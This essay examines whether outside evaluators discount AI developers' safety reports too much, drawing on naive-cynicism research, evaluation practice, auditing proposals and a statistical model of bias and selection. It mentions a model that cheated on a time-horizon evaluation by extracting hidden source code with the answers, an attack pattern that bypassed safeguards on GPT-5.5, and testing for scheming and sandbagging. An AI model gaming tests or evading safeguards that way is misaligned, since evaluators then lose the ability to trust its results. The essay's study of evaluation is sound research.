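# Do external evaluators discount AI developers' own safety results too much? Naïve cynicism and the effect of shared-goal framing

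## What is naïve cynicism, and what do outside evaluators do with developers' safety results?

Naïve cynicism is the tendency to expect other people's judgements to be more self-serving than they are. The term comes from Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich's *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment* (1999). They asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide credit and blame for joint results and to guess how others would divide them.

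The same tendency could matter in the evaluation of artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and report the results, and outside organisations must decide how far to believe those reports. If they overestimate how much the companies skew their results in their own favour, they will discard good evidence, and if they underestimate it, they will make bad evidence look independently confirmed.

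### Cynicism, distrust and naïve realism

Suppose Anna and Ben cook a dinner together, each does half the work, and the dinner goes well. Anna expects that if a friend asked Ben in private, he would claim 70 percent of the credit. When the friend asks, he claims 52 percent. Anna expected Ben to overclaim by 20 points, but he overclaimed by 2, and the 18-point difference is her naïve cynicism. In this invented example, Ben does have a small bias in his own favour, but Anna overestimates it. Her guess alone wouldn't show that she was too cynical. We would also need to know what Ben claims when asked and have some idea of who did the work.

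If Ben had claimed 70 percent, Anna's guess would have been an accurate case of ordinary distrust. Distrust is often accurate. For example, a reader who discounts a drug company's account of its own drug may be right to do so.

Naïve realism often appears alongside naïve cynicism but is a different idea. *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) describes naïve realists as people who take their own understanding of the world to be a direct perception of how things are, and who therefore see those who disagree as uninformed or biased. Naïve realism is thus a belief about one's own perception, while naïve cynicism is a prediction about someone else, which a person can make whether or not there is a disagreement to explain.

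An experiment by Ehrlinger and colleagues suggests where such predictions come from. Some Cornell undergraduates rated their own chances, compared with other students', of six events such as getting an attractive job offer or suffering from lung cancer. Others each read one of those students' ratings. Both groups then marked on a line how much they thought wishful thinking had affected the ratings. Students who judged someone else saw more bias the further the ratings strayed from what people expected a typical student to say (a correlation of .45), while the correlation was practically zero for students who judged themselves. Ehrlinger and colleagues propose that people look inward for signs of their own bias, find none, and judge everyone else by a general theory of how interested parties behave. The experiment did not measure how biased the ratings actually were, so it does not show whether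 the suspicion was excessive.

Someone who reads a company's safety report is in the same position as the students who judged others. The reader cannot see the company's reasoning and has to rely on a theory, most likely that a firm with a product to release will lean towards reassuring results. That theory may be right, or it may be right about the direction of the bias but overstate its size.

### What developers report

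Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's training, test results and safety measures. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, describes how the company filters personal information out of training data and how it trains its models to reason before they answer. Cards often summarise outside evaluators' work too, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often leave out details of method and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

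Some of the results that developers report are ability scores, which measure how well a model does at tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network. Low scores serve a developer's interests because they make release easier to justify. But a developer can easily get a low score without any dishonesty if its testers put too little effort into getting the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. When the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent, and it was still improving at the highest budget. A company that stopped at the smaller budget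 would have led readers to underestimate the model's ability, even though the score it reported was accurate.

Developers also report rates of harmful behaviour, meaning how often a model deceives, cheats or evades restrictions in staged tests or in the company's own daily use. They report safeguard tests, which check whether refusals, filters and monitors withstand attacks. These results also depend on effort, in this case the attacker's. OpenAI recounts in the same document that the institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied.

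Written assurances are another kind of result, and the hardest to check. In them, a company states how it tested or trained its model, often describing matters that no outsider can see. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. The public cannot weigh those answers in full because METR redacted the checklist's specific language from its published evaluation, as Lucas Sato explained in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

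### What an evaluator can measure for itself

The small group of external evaluators with privileged access includes METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme or deliberately underperform; SecureBio, which tests knowledge of virology; and the British and American governments' testing institutes. Most outsiders who assess AI models have only an ordinary user's access, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Developers grant deeper access voluntarily and set conditions on it. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, that it reviews their publications before release, and that it offers all of them payment, which some decline. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models.

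How much an evaluator must take on trust depends on the purpose of the assessment. *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models, so these categories reflect the developers' view of what outside assessment is for, but they are still useful for identifying who holds the evidence.

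In confirmation, the evaluator examines the developer's own tests. It may re-run them with the same prompts and scoring, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. To do this, it needs the developer to provide a near-identical copy of the model and full documentation. With less effort, it may review the method without re-running anything. A reviewer can then notice that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving more than real attacks, but will miss errors that appear only when the test runs. In a third form, the holistic review, the evaluator traces the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. This kind of review relies on documents that describe how safeguards should operate, which may differ from how they do.

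Evaluators rely most on the developer's word when they confirm a result without re-running the work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith on many of the claims, and it warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence from Anthropic included an internal review of the company's report, some results of internal monitoring and the list of questions from a staff survey. Sometimes a re-run is impractical. For the release of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them by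 further training. It asked outsiders to criticise the experiments but not to repeat them, on the ground that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure.

In robustness work, the evaluator gathers its own evidence. It chooses its own tests, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might, to see whether the developer's conclusion holds. It still has to trust that the model it received is the one the company will deploy. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks. For example, OpenAI had biology specialists try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much the model would help a novice. Because these specialists mainly produce new evidence, they seldom have to decide how far to discount someone else's.

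These functions mix in practice, and an evaluator that sets out to measure for itself can end up relying on the developer. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheating attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, citing the long-run trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

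### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing to make outsiders less dependent on such sharing. Independent experts with deep access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because one public product can get a clean result while the company has a riskier system elsewhere.

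The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor still has to assume. The proposal's costs are loose estimates, and its dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal information | Company statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000; feasible already |
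| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; test logs, internal documents, interviews across departments | The areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
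| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The difference matters for bias because AAL-2 is the level at which an auditor could detect that a developer had selected its favourable results. At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between policy and paperwork. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has been more cautious about the word "audit", writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything".

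An AAL-1 auditor takes most company statements at face value and guards against error by drawing only limited conclusions. An example conclusion at this level is that, within a three-week evaluation, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Three weeks of limited access would justify this caution even towards a perfectly candid company, so the wording need not reflect any belief about the developer's honesty, though a developer might well read it as distrust.

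The case for auditing also rests on an expectation of bias. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves, given how this has worked in other industries, and that commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams. As in the Cornell experiment, this argument relies on a general theory of how interested parties behave, though here much more history supports it. The argument supports some discount, meaning a gap between what a developer reports and what the reader concludes, but doesn't establish how large it should be.

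The charge of naïve cynicism is that external evaluators discount developers' safety results by more than the actual bias and noise in them would justify, because they overestimate the bias. Cautious conclusions alone cannot establish this, since an evaluator may be cautious for lack of access. A second claim is that presenting evaluator and developer as working towards the same goal, with the evidence unchanged, should shrink the discount, because people seem to expect less self-serving judgement from someone they regard as a partner. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether the discount was too large to begin with. No published study appears to have tested either claim on people who evaluate AI systems.

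## What did Kruger and Gilovich find, and how far can it be relied on?

Anna's guess in the dinner example was too cynical because Ben claimed far less credit than she expected. Kruger and Gilovich looked for the same gap in real pairs. They asked about bad outcomes as well as good ones because earlier research on housework had shown that people can claim too much without being vain.

### Why couples claim more than 100 percent

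In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly separately asked husbands and wives how responsible each was for various household activities. (This is not the Lee Ross who worked with Ehrlinger and Gilovich.) Each couple's two shares tended to add up to more than 100 percent. If a wife puts her share of the washing-up at 60 percent and her husband puts his at 55, at least one estimate is too high, but the total doesn't show which.

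Memory explains why spouses claimed too much responsibility both for chores such as washing dishes and for causing arguments. People are present for everything they do themselves but only part of what their partner does, so they recall their own contributions more easily. Vanity doesn't explain both results, because a vain spouse would claim too little responsibility for arguments. Later experiments with groups also fit the memory explanation, since members claim a smaller share when researchers first get them to think about what the others contributed.

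Claiming a large share of the credit for a good outcome is therefore weak evidence of vanity. Suppose Anna and Ben cook many dinners together and always share the work equally. Some dinners go well and others are burnt. The invented figures below show how much of the responsibility Ben would claim under different explanations.

| What shapes Ben's answer | Share he claims of the good dinners | Share he claims of the burnt ones | Difference |
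|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; he is accurate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Memory alone | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Vanity alone | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Memory and vanity | 66% | 50% | 16 |

The difference in the right-hand column is the self-serving tilt. A better memory for one's own work raises claims of both credit and blame and leaves the tilt at zero, while vanity raises claims of credit and lowers claims of blame. Ben's two extra points in the earlier example could have come from memory alone. If so, Anna was wrong about his motive as well as the size of his claim.

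Averaging the tilt over both partners also lets a researcher measure bias without finding out who was really responsible for each dinner. Ben might deserve more of the credit for good dinners than of the blame for burnt ones, so a tilt of plus 10 points could be accurate. But the true shares within a couple always add up to 100 percent, so if Ben's true tilt is plus 10, Anna's must be minus 10, and their average is zero. People who evaluate AI systems can't use this method, because the results of safety tests don't have to add up to a fixed total.

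### What the four studies compared

Kruger and Gilovich ran a separate study with each of four groups, including married couples and darts players, and asked every group about both good and bad joint results. In this design, naïve cynicism is the amount of bias people expected in others' answers minus the amount those answers showed.

Later summaries of the paper describe the same pattern in all four groups. People took about as much responsibility for bad outcomes as for good ones, but they expected their partners to take more for the good than for the bad, and they overestimated how much the partners would do so. The abstract and the usual summaries give the direction of this error but not the percentages, so readers can't tell from them whether participants expected a gap of 5 points or 30, which matters for applying the finding elsewhere.

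One strength of the design is that the people who predicted answers were similar to the people who gave them. Among the couples, the same spouses who expected slanted answers from their partners gave even-handed answers about themselves. So the gap can't have arisen because a fair-minded group was describing a more selfish one.

The setting is less reassuring. A darts player who fills in a researcher's form loses nothing by admitting to a bad throw, and might describe it differently in front of the team. If participants based their predictions on how their partners usually talk, some of their apparent cynicism may have come from misjudging the situation rather than the people. A company that publishes a safety report has much more at stake, so its actual bias may be correspondingly larger.

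### When people expect less bias

According to summaries of the paper, people are less cynical when the other person has no stake in the judgement, is on their side, or is their spouse in a happy marriage.

Participants were especially likely to expect a self-serving answer from someone with a vested interest, but expected a dispassionate person to give an answer much like their own. Their suspicion therefore reflected a belief about how a stake affects judgement, rather than a low opinion of everyone's judgement. AI developers have a stake in their own test results, so they should attract this suspicion. But a stake can also increase actual bias, and if suspicion and bias rise together, readers' greater suspicion doesn't make their estimates of bias less accurate.

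People were also less cynical about those they saw as part of their own group or as working with them. A researcher can randomly assign players to be asked about either a teammate or an opponent, though it is unclear from the summaries how far Kruger and Gilovich did so. Even random assignment wouldn't isolate the effect of a common goal, because a darts player knows teammates better than opponents, likes them more, and has probably heard them admit to playing badly. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to assign strangers to cooperate or compete, or keep the relationship the same and change only how it is described. Shared-goal framing changes only the description, so the comparison of teammates with opponents is only indirect evidence for its effect.

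The result for happy marriages is only a correlation, because experimenters can't assign people to happy marriages. Happiness may make spouses more charitable, or charitable expectations may make marriages happier by preventing quarrels. Fair-minded people may also marry one another, which would give them good reason both to be happy and to expect fairness.

In all three cases, less suspicion need not mean less error. Suppose players expect a tilt of 20 points from opponents and 10 from teammates, while the real tilts are 15 and 5. They are less suspicious of their teammates, but they overestimate both tilts by 5 points. To show that being on the same side improves judgement, a researcher has to measure how both kinds of partner actually answer and compare the players' errors about each.

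Kruger and Gilovich found cynicism even among people with a real shared goal, such as spouses running a household and partners trying to win a game. A shared goal evidently doesn't remove the suspicion. One likely reason is that people who want the same result can still compete over the credit. When two people divide 100 percent of the responsibility for a clean kitchen, every point that one takes comes from the other. Likewise, an evaluator and a developer may both want a safe model, while only the developer benefits if the report makes it look safe. If some cynicism remains after years of marriage, a sentence about partnership at the top of a document is unlikely to remove all of it. How much the shared goal had already reduced the couples' cynicism is unknown without comparable figures for people who had no common goal.

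### Do people overestimate self-interest in general?

The case for naïve cynicism as a general habit is stronger if people exaggerate the pull of self-interest on other kinds of behaviour, not just on claims about credit and blame. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) reviews much of the relevant research. Gilovich also co-wrote the 1999 paper, so the review isn't an independent check on the earlier findings, but it describes several studies by other people.

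The closest support comes from studies that Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published in 1998. Their participants overestimated how much money would influence people's decisions about whether to give blood, and how far smokers and non-smokers would disagree about whether particular smoking restrictions were legitimate. The participants claimed, however, that such motives would not affect their own answers. In a related 1999 study, Chip Heath found that workers thought their colleagues worked mainly for financial rewards, but described themselves as working mainly for things like the chance to learn new skills.

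Nicholas Epley and David Dunning got a different result in 2000, when they asked students to predict what they themselves and an average student would do in situations where self-interest might matter, such as buying flowers to support a campus charity drive. The students expected self-interest to have little effect on their own decisions and a considerable effect on other people's. Their predictions about others were generally accurate, but they underestimated how much self-interest would influence their own behaviour, which it affected as much as everyone else's.

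Miller and Ratner's result and Epley and Dunning's can both be true, because people can be right about how often others behave selfishly and still overestimate the effect of an incentive. Suppose that 60 in 100 people agree to give blood when paid and 50 agree when not paid. Someone who guesses 60 and 30 has the paid figure right but estimates the effect of the money as 30 points instead of 10. Miller and Ratner asked about differences like this one, between people with and without a reason to favour an answer, whereas Epley and Dunning asked how people would act when generosity meant giving something up.

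Epley and Dunning's students rated others as more selfish than themselves, as a naïve cynic would, but their only mistake was seeing themselves too favorably. A gap between how people see themselves and how they see others therefore doesn't establish cynicism. Establishing it requires checking people's predictions about others against what those others did.

Much of the best-known research in this area has no such check. In a 2002 study by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, Stanford undergraduates rated how much they and the "average American" showed eight documented biases, including taking credit for success while denying responsibility for failure, and letting self-interest colour one's view of the greater good. Students rated themselves as less prone to bias, which the researchers called the bias blind spot. Other researchers have since replicated this result and found that the gap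 between self and others is wider for biases than for ordinary personal shortcomings. But the ratings don't measure how biased the average American actually is. Students at a selective university could be right that they are somewhat less prone to a few of these biases, though their own impression is little reason to think they are less prone to all eight.

The table below sorts the studies by what the researchers compared the predictions with. It includes a 1999 experiment by Leaf Van Boven, Akiko Kamada and Gilovich, in which participants gave a speech for a position the experimenters had assigned them. The participants then predicted how much an observer would think the speech reflected their real opinion.

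| Study | What people judged | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger and Gilovich | How others would divide credit and blame | The others' answers | People expected too much self-serving bias |
| Miller and Ratner | The effect of payment or of a personal stake on others | The others' responses | People expected too large an effect |
| Van Boven, Kamada and Gilovich | How far observers would mistake an assigned speech for a real opinion | The observers' ratings | People expected too large a mistake |
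| Epley and Dunning | Selfish choices by others and by themselves | Actual choices | About right on others, too flattering on themselves |
| Heath | What motivates colleagues and themselves | Workers' accounts of their own motives | A gap that could come from either side |
| Pronin, Lin and Ross | Proneness to eight biases in others and in themselves | Nothing outside the ratings | A gap that could come from either side |

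Three of the four studies that checked the predictions suggest that people are too suspicious of others, but Gilovich was an author of two of them. The Van Boven experiment concerns a bias other than self-interest, because an observer gains nothing by taking an assigned speech at face value. People may overestimate many kinds of bias in others, including self-interest.

If Epley and Dunning's pattern held for AI companies, the companies would be the ones making the mistake. An outside evaluator who expected a developer's results to favour the developer would be about right, and the developer's staff, who know they meant to be fair, would feel insulted by an accurate discount.

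### The introspection illusion

Ehrlinger and colleagues explained the Cornell results by proposing that people look inward to judge their own bias but apply a general theory to judge everyone else's. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross had already proposed this explanation. In one of their illustrations, a manager wonders whether liking a colleague named Jane is affecting a judgement of her plan to reorganise the sales strategy. The manager reasons that Jane's sales estimates look optimistic, but that she knows her staff and the market and has more to lose than anyone if sales fall short. The manager finds good reasons and no trace of favouritism, and concludes that the judgement is sound.

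Favouritism seldom leaves a trace in people's conscious thoughts. They can report what they were thinking, but much research suggests that the processes that bias a judgement usually run outside awareness, so failing to notice a bias doesn't show that it was absent. The manager may freely admit to having been biased on other occasions. People can also remember times when they accepted unwelcome evidence, and these memories make them more confident that they are fair. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this misplaced faith in looking inward the introspection illusion.

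People trust other people's introspection less than their own. If Jane's manager assures a rival department that favouritism played no part in a decision, the rivals will treat this as one possible explanation among several. They will notice that the decision suits the manager's friend and infer that friendship contributed to it. They may well be right. The illusion is people's faith in their own introspection, and it is reasonable to doubt someone else's because it is no more reliable.

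For this reason, the introspection illusion explains the bias blind spot better than it explains naïve cynicism. It explains why people underestimate their own bias, which alone would make them think others are more biased than they are themselves. To overestimate how biased others actually are, people must also rely on a theory that overstates how much motives bias judgment.

That theory could mislead people because interests and facts often coincide. According to Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, when someone's judgement matches an obvious motive, observers assume that the motive helped to produce it. But a husband who did most of the washing-up will say so, and so will a vain husband who did half. An observer who attributes every convenient claim to self-interest will be too suspicious of the first man and roughly right about the second. A developer with a safe model would report reassuring results,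 as would one that had tested carelessly, so a reassuring report alone does little to show which of them wrote it.

Self-flattery may also play a part, since people like to believe they are fairer than others. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross accept that the blind spot can serve this purpose but argue that self-flattery doesn't fully explain it. Another possible source is general cynicism, which *Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) defines as the attitude that people are primarily motivated by self-interest. The paper describes it as a paradox that many people are cynical even though cynicism is associated with numerous negative outcomes. This outlook could supply the overly strong theory of motives, and it might persist because people who never trust others get little feedback that would correct them. It differs from naïve cynicism, though, since a generally cynical person may predict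 a particular partner's answers correctly and an otherwise trusting person may misjudge one rival badly.

### How self-serving people actually are

In Kruger and Gilovich's studies, people took roughly as much blame as credit, but other researchers have found that people take more credit than blame. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 participants rated their own responsibility higher after good outcomes than after bad ones, whether they decided alone, in pairs or in groups. The standardised difference (the average difference divided by how much it varied between people) ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, which psychologists usually call medium to large. When choices were forced, the difference was smaller (0.27) and not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the difference to be larger when people decided with others, but found no evidence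 that it was.

The expectation that a partner will take more credit than blame therefore has a real basis, and naïve cynicism at most exaggerates this tendency. This makes the percentages missing from accounts of the 1999 paper more important. If the size of the tendency varies with the task, from about zero to substantial, the same expectation could be excessive in one setting and accurate in another.

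The tilt may not be selfish, either. *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* cites earlier work in which people also assigned more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones when they judged their own group or another person. Someone who says "I did well" after a success and "we were unlucky" after a failure may be applying a rule they would apply just as readily to a colleague. An observer who attributes the difference to vanity would predict the answer correctly but be wrong about the reason. That mistake matters little to a reader of a safety report, because how much to discount the report depends on how far such reports err, whether or not anyone intended the error.

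### Has anyone repeated the studies?

No published replication of Kruger and Gilovich's studies appears to exist. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, maintains an atlas of replication attempts that covers more than 4,400 original findings, according to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* The atlas's page *Studies published in the 1990s* lists 182 studies but not Kruger and Gilovich's 1999 paper. Another 1999 paper by Kruger, on why people rate themselves below average at difficult skills, has two successful replications, and Miller and Ratner's work on self-interest has one.

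Most psychology papers have never been retested, so absence from the atlas is not a sign of failure. But confidence in the finding has to rest on the original studies and on how often similar findings replicate. Replication Index, a website on the credibility of research, cites a 2026 article by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of the originally significant claims replicated. That rate covers a wide range of research. The 1999 finding may be somewhat more likely to replicate, because Kruger and Gilovich obtained the pattern in four quite different groups and Miller and Ratner's neighbouring result has survived a retest. However, the same researchers ran all four studies using much the same method, so a flaw in that method would have affected them all.

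People in everyday partnerships therefore probably expect more self-serving answers than they get. The evidence that a common goal reduces this expectation is weaker, because it comes from comparisons within the same unreplicated paper, one of which is only a correlation. Neither finding shows how much, if at all, AI evaluators should reduce their discount of developers' results.

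## When is a discount too large, and how could it be measured?

Test results are noisy and developers have reasons to make their models look good, so an evaluator is usually right to discount a developer's reported results somewhat. The right size of the discount depends on a few quantities that a simple model can combine.

### The warranted discount

Suppose a developer scores a model on a safety index from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The index and its numbers are invented. The reported score, r, has three parts:

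r = true value + bias + noise

Noise is random error, which averages to zero and would change if the developer repeated the tests. Bias is the amount by which this report overstates the model's safety. It varies between reports, and its average across developers' reports is the reporting bias.

A reader also has some idea of how safe the model is before opening the report, perhaps from testing earlier models. Call this first guess m. If the reader's uncertainty about each part follows a bell curve, the best way to combine the guess with the report is:

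estimate = m + k × (r − assumed bias − m)

The reader subtracts the assumed bias from the score, compares the result with the first guess, and moves a fraction k of the way towards it. The fraction depends on how uncertain the reader is about each part:

k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance + bias-uncertainty variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. The prior variance describes how uncertain the reader is about the model before reading the report, and the bias-uncertainty variance describes how uncertain the reader is about the inflation in this one report. The reader relies almost entirely on the corrected score when k is near 1 and almost ignores the report when k is near 0.

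Suppose a developer reports a score of 96. The reader expected 90, with a prior SD of 4, and the noise and the bias uncertainty each have an SD of 2, so k is 16 ÷ (16 + 4 + 4), or two-thirds. If developers' reports are inflated by 2 points on average, a well-informed reader subtracts 2 and gets 94. That is 4 points above the expected 90, so the reader moves up two-thirds of that, to 92.67. A reader who assumes 5 points of bias subtracts 5, gets 91, and concludes 90.67.

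The second reader has taken 5.33 points off the developer's score. The table builds up that discount one reason at a time.

| Reason for the discount | Points |
|---|---|
| Noise in the test | 1.20 |
| An average bias of 2 points | 1.60 |
| Uncertainty about the bias in this report | 0.53 |
| Assuming a bias of 5 points instead of 2 | 2.00 |

Only the last 2 points of the gap are excess discount. The other 3.33 are warranted, so a critic who blamed the whole gap on cynicism would overstate its effect more than twofold. The excess is smaller than the reader's 3-point error about bias because the reader gives the report only two-thirds weight. A reader who gives developers' reports very little weight can greatly overestimate their bias without much effect on the final estimate.

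The warranted discount also depends on how surprising the score is. If the same developer had reported 84, the well-informed reader would have raised it to 84.67, because a score that unexpectedly low is probably due partly to noise. An evaluator who subtracts the same number of points from every report is therefore weighing the evidence incorrectly.

A reader can discount too much without overestimating the average bias. If the well-informed reader had started from a first guess of 86 instead of 90, the estimate would be 91.33. Keeping the guess at 90 but doubling the SD of the bias uncertainty to 4 would lower k to 0.44 and give an estimate of 91.78. Both estimates are too low if the original figures were right, but neither reflects naïve cynicism, because the reader still assumes the correct average bias of 2 points.

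### Predictable and unpredictable bias

Medical statisticians use the same kind of model to combine studies of uneven quality. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) subtract the expected bias from each study's result and give the study less weight the more uncertain that bias is. They applied the method to a preventive treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. An official appraisal had found 11 relevant studies, only one of them a randomised trial, and had based its main conclusions on two. Turner and colleagues kept more of the evidence and adjusted it for bias. The estimated effect of the treatment grew by about 10 percent, and the variance of the estimate almost tripled.

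Looking hard for bias thus left them with a stronger result but less confidence in it. Correcting for bias doesn't always mean lowering a result, and a reader who expects every correction to go against the developer is assuming something about the direction of the correction as well as its size.

An economic model published by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia in 2000 shows the difference between subtracting a bias and giving a report less weight. In the model, a manager reports a company's earnings to investors and can slant the report, though doing so has some downside for the manager. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) explains that investors who know exactly what the manager wants can work out the bias and subtract it, so they learn as much from the report as from an honest one. Investors give the report less weight only when they are unsure of the manager's motive.

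Everyone knows roughly what an AI company hopes its safety report will show. On this model, that knowledge justifies subtracting the expected bias from the reported result, but not dismissing the report because "they would say that." Outsiders seldom know how strongly the company's hopes affected a particular test, and this uncertainty is a good reason to give the result less weight.

In the model, the manager slants the report more when investors rely on it more, and less when slanting does the manager more harm. If evaluators stopped discounting, developers would gain more from inflating their results, and the average bias would probably rise. So even a clear finding that evaluators discount by more than the present bias would not show that they could safely stop discounting.

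Specialists can also misjudge the size of the bias. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues concluded from a large sample of companies that earnings management, the slanting of reported profits, is probably less common than academic accounting papers suggest.

### The best of several honest runs

Suppose the developer runs the safety test five times and reports the best result. Each run is unbiased and equally noisy, and nobody alters a number. The reported score will still be too high, on average by 1.16 SDs of the noise, or 2.3 points on the index. The staff may not realise they are choosing between results. If they look for faults in a run only when its result is bad, they will select favourable runs while believing they are fixing errors.

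*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst has an unbiased but noisy estimate of each. The highest estimate will be about 0.85 SDs above zero on average, so whoever picks that option should expect disappointment. The inflation grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

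| Independent runs, best one reported | Average inflation in SDs of noise | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

These figures let a reader state a vague suspicion precisely enough to check it. In the example, the actual bias of 2 points is about what a developer would produce by reporting the best of four runs. A reader who assumes 5 points must believe that the developer picked the best of about a hundred runs, or that something besides selection, such as weak elicitation, contributed to the bias.

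Selection on this scale happens, at least for rankings of general quality. On Chatbot Arena, users compare models' answers, and their votes determine the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only their preferred version's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered models on the real site and found that submitting several entries gave an advantage even when the models were identical.

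Before one release, Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 in this way. But versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a lucky high score is less likely among them than among 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders can't see how many versions were tested or how similar they are.

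Yang and Chen therefore ask how many versions a company could have tested before its claim lost statistical support, rather than guess how many it did test. In one illustration, a claim keeps that support with up to 17 hidden versions, provided that the scores of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56. An evaluator could likewise report that a safety result would still meet the safety threshold if it were the best of ten runs, but not if it were the best of fifty. Such a statement doesn't accuse the developer of anything, and the developer can answer it by publishing all the runs.

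### When a wrong clearance costs more than a wrong hold

Evaluators, and the officials who rely on them, often have to decide whether a model should be released. Suppose that clearing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 20 × p from clearing it and 1 − p from holding it back. Clearing it is better only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure that the model is safe should therefore hold it back, even if the developer is honest.

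An excess discount of 2 points can change a decision. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score on the invented index is below 88, and that after reading the report, each reader's uncertainty about that score has an SD of about 2.3 points. The well-informed reader, whose estimate is 92.67, puts the chance of danger at 2.2 percent and clears the model. The cynical reader, whose estimate is 90.67, puts it at 12 percent and does not clear it.

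But a well-informed reader who thought a wrong clearance 50 times as bad as a wrong hold would also hold, because the limit would then be 1/51, or just under 2 percent. Someone who saw only that both readers refused to clear the model couldn't tell which of them had misjudged the developer. Researchers studying naïve cynicism therefore have to ask evaluators what they believe rather than infer it from their recommendations.

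Evaluators also do better when they leave the consequences of a wrong estimate out of the estimate itself. If an evaluator lowers a score as a precaution and a government agency then applies its own safety margin, the agency unknowingly counts the same risk twice.

### What to infer from silence

In the economic theory of disclosure, assuming the worst about a missing result can be rational rather than cynical. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the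 box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

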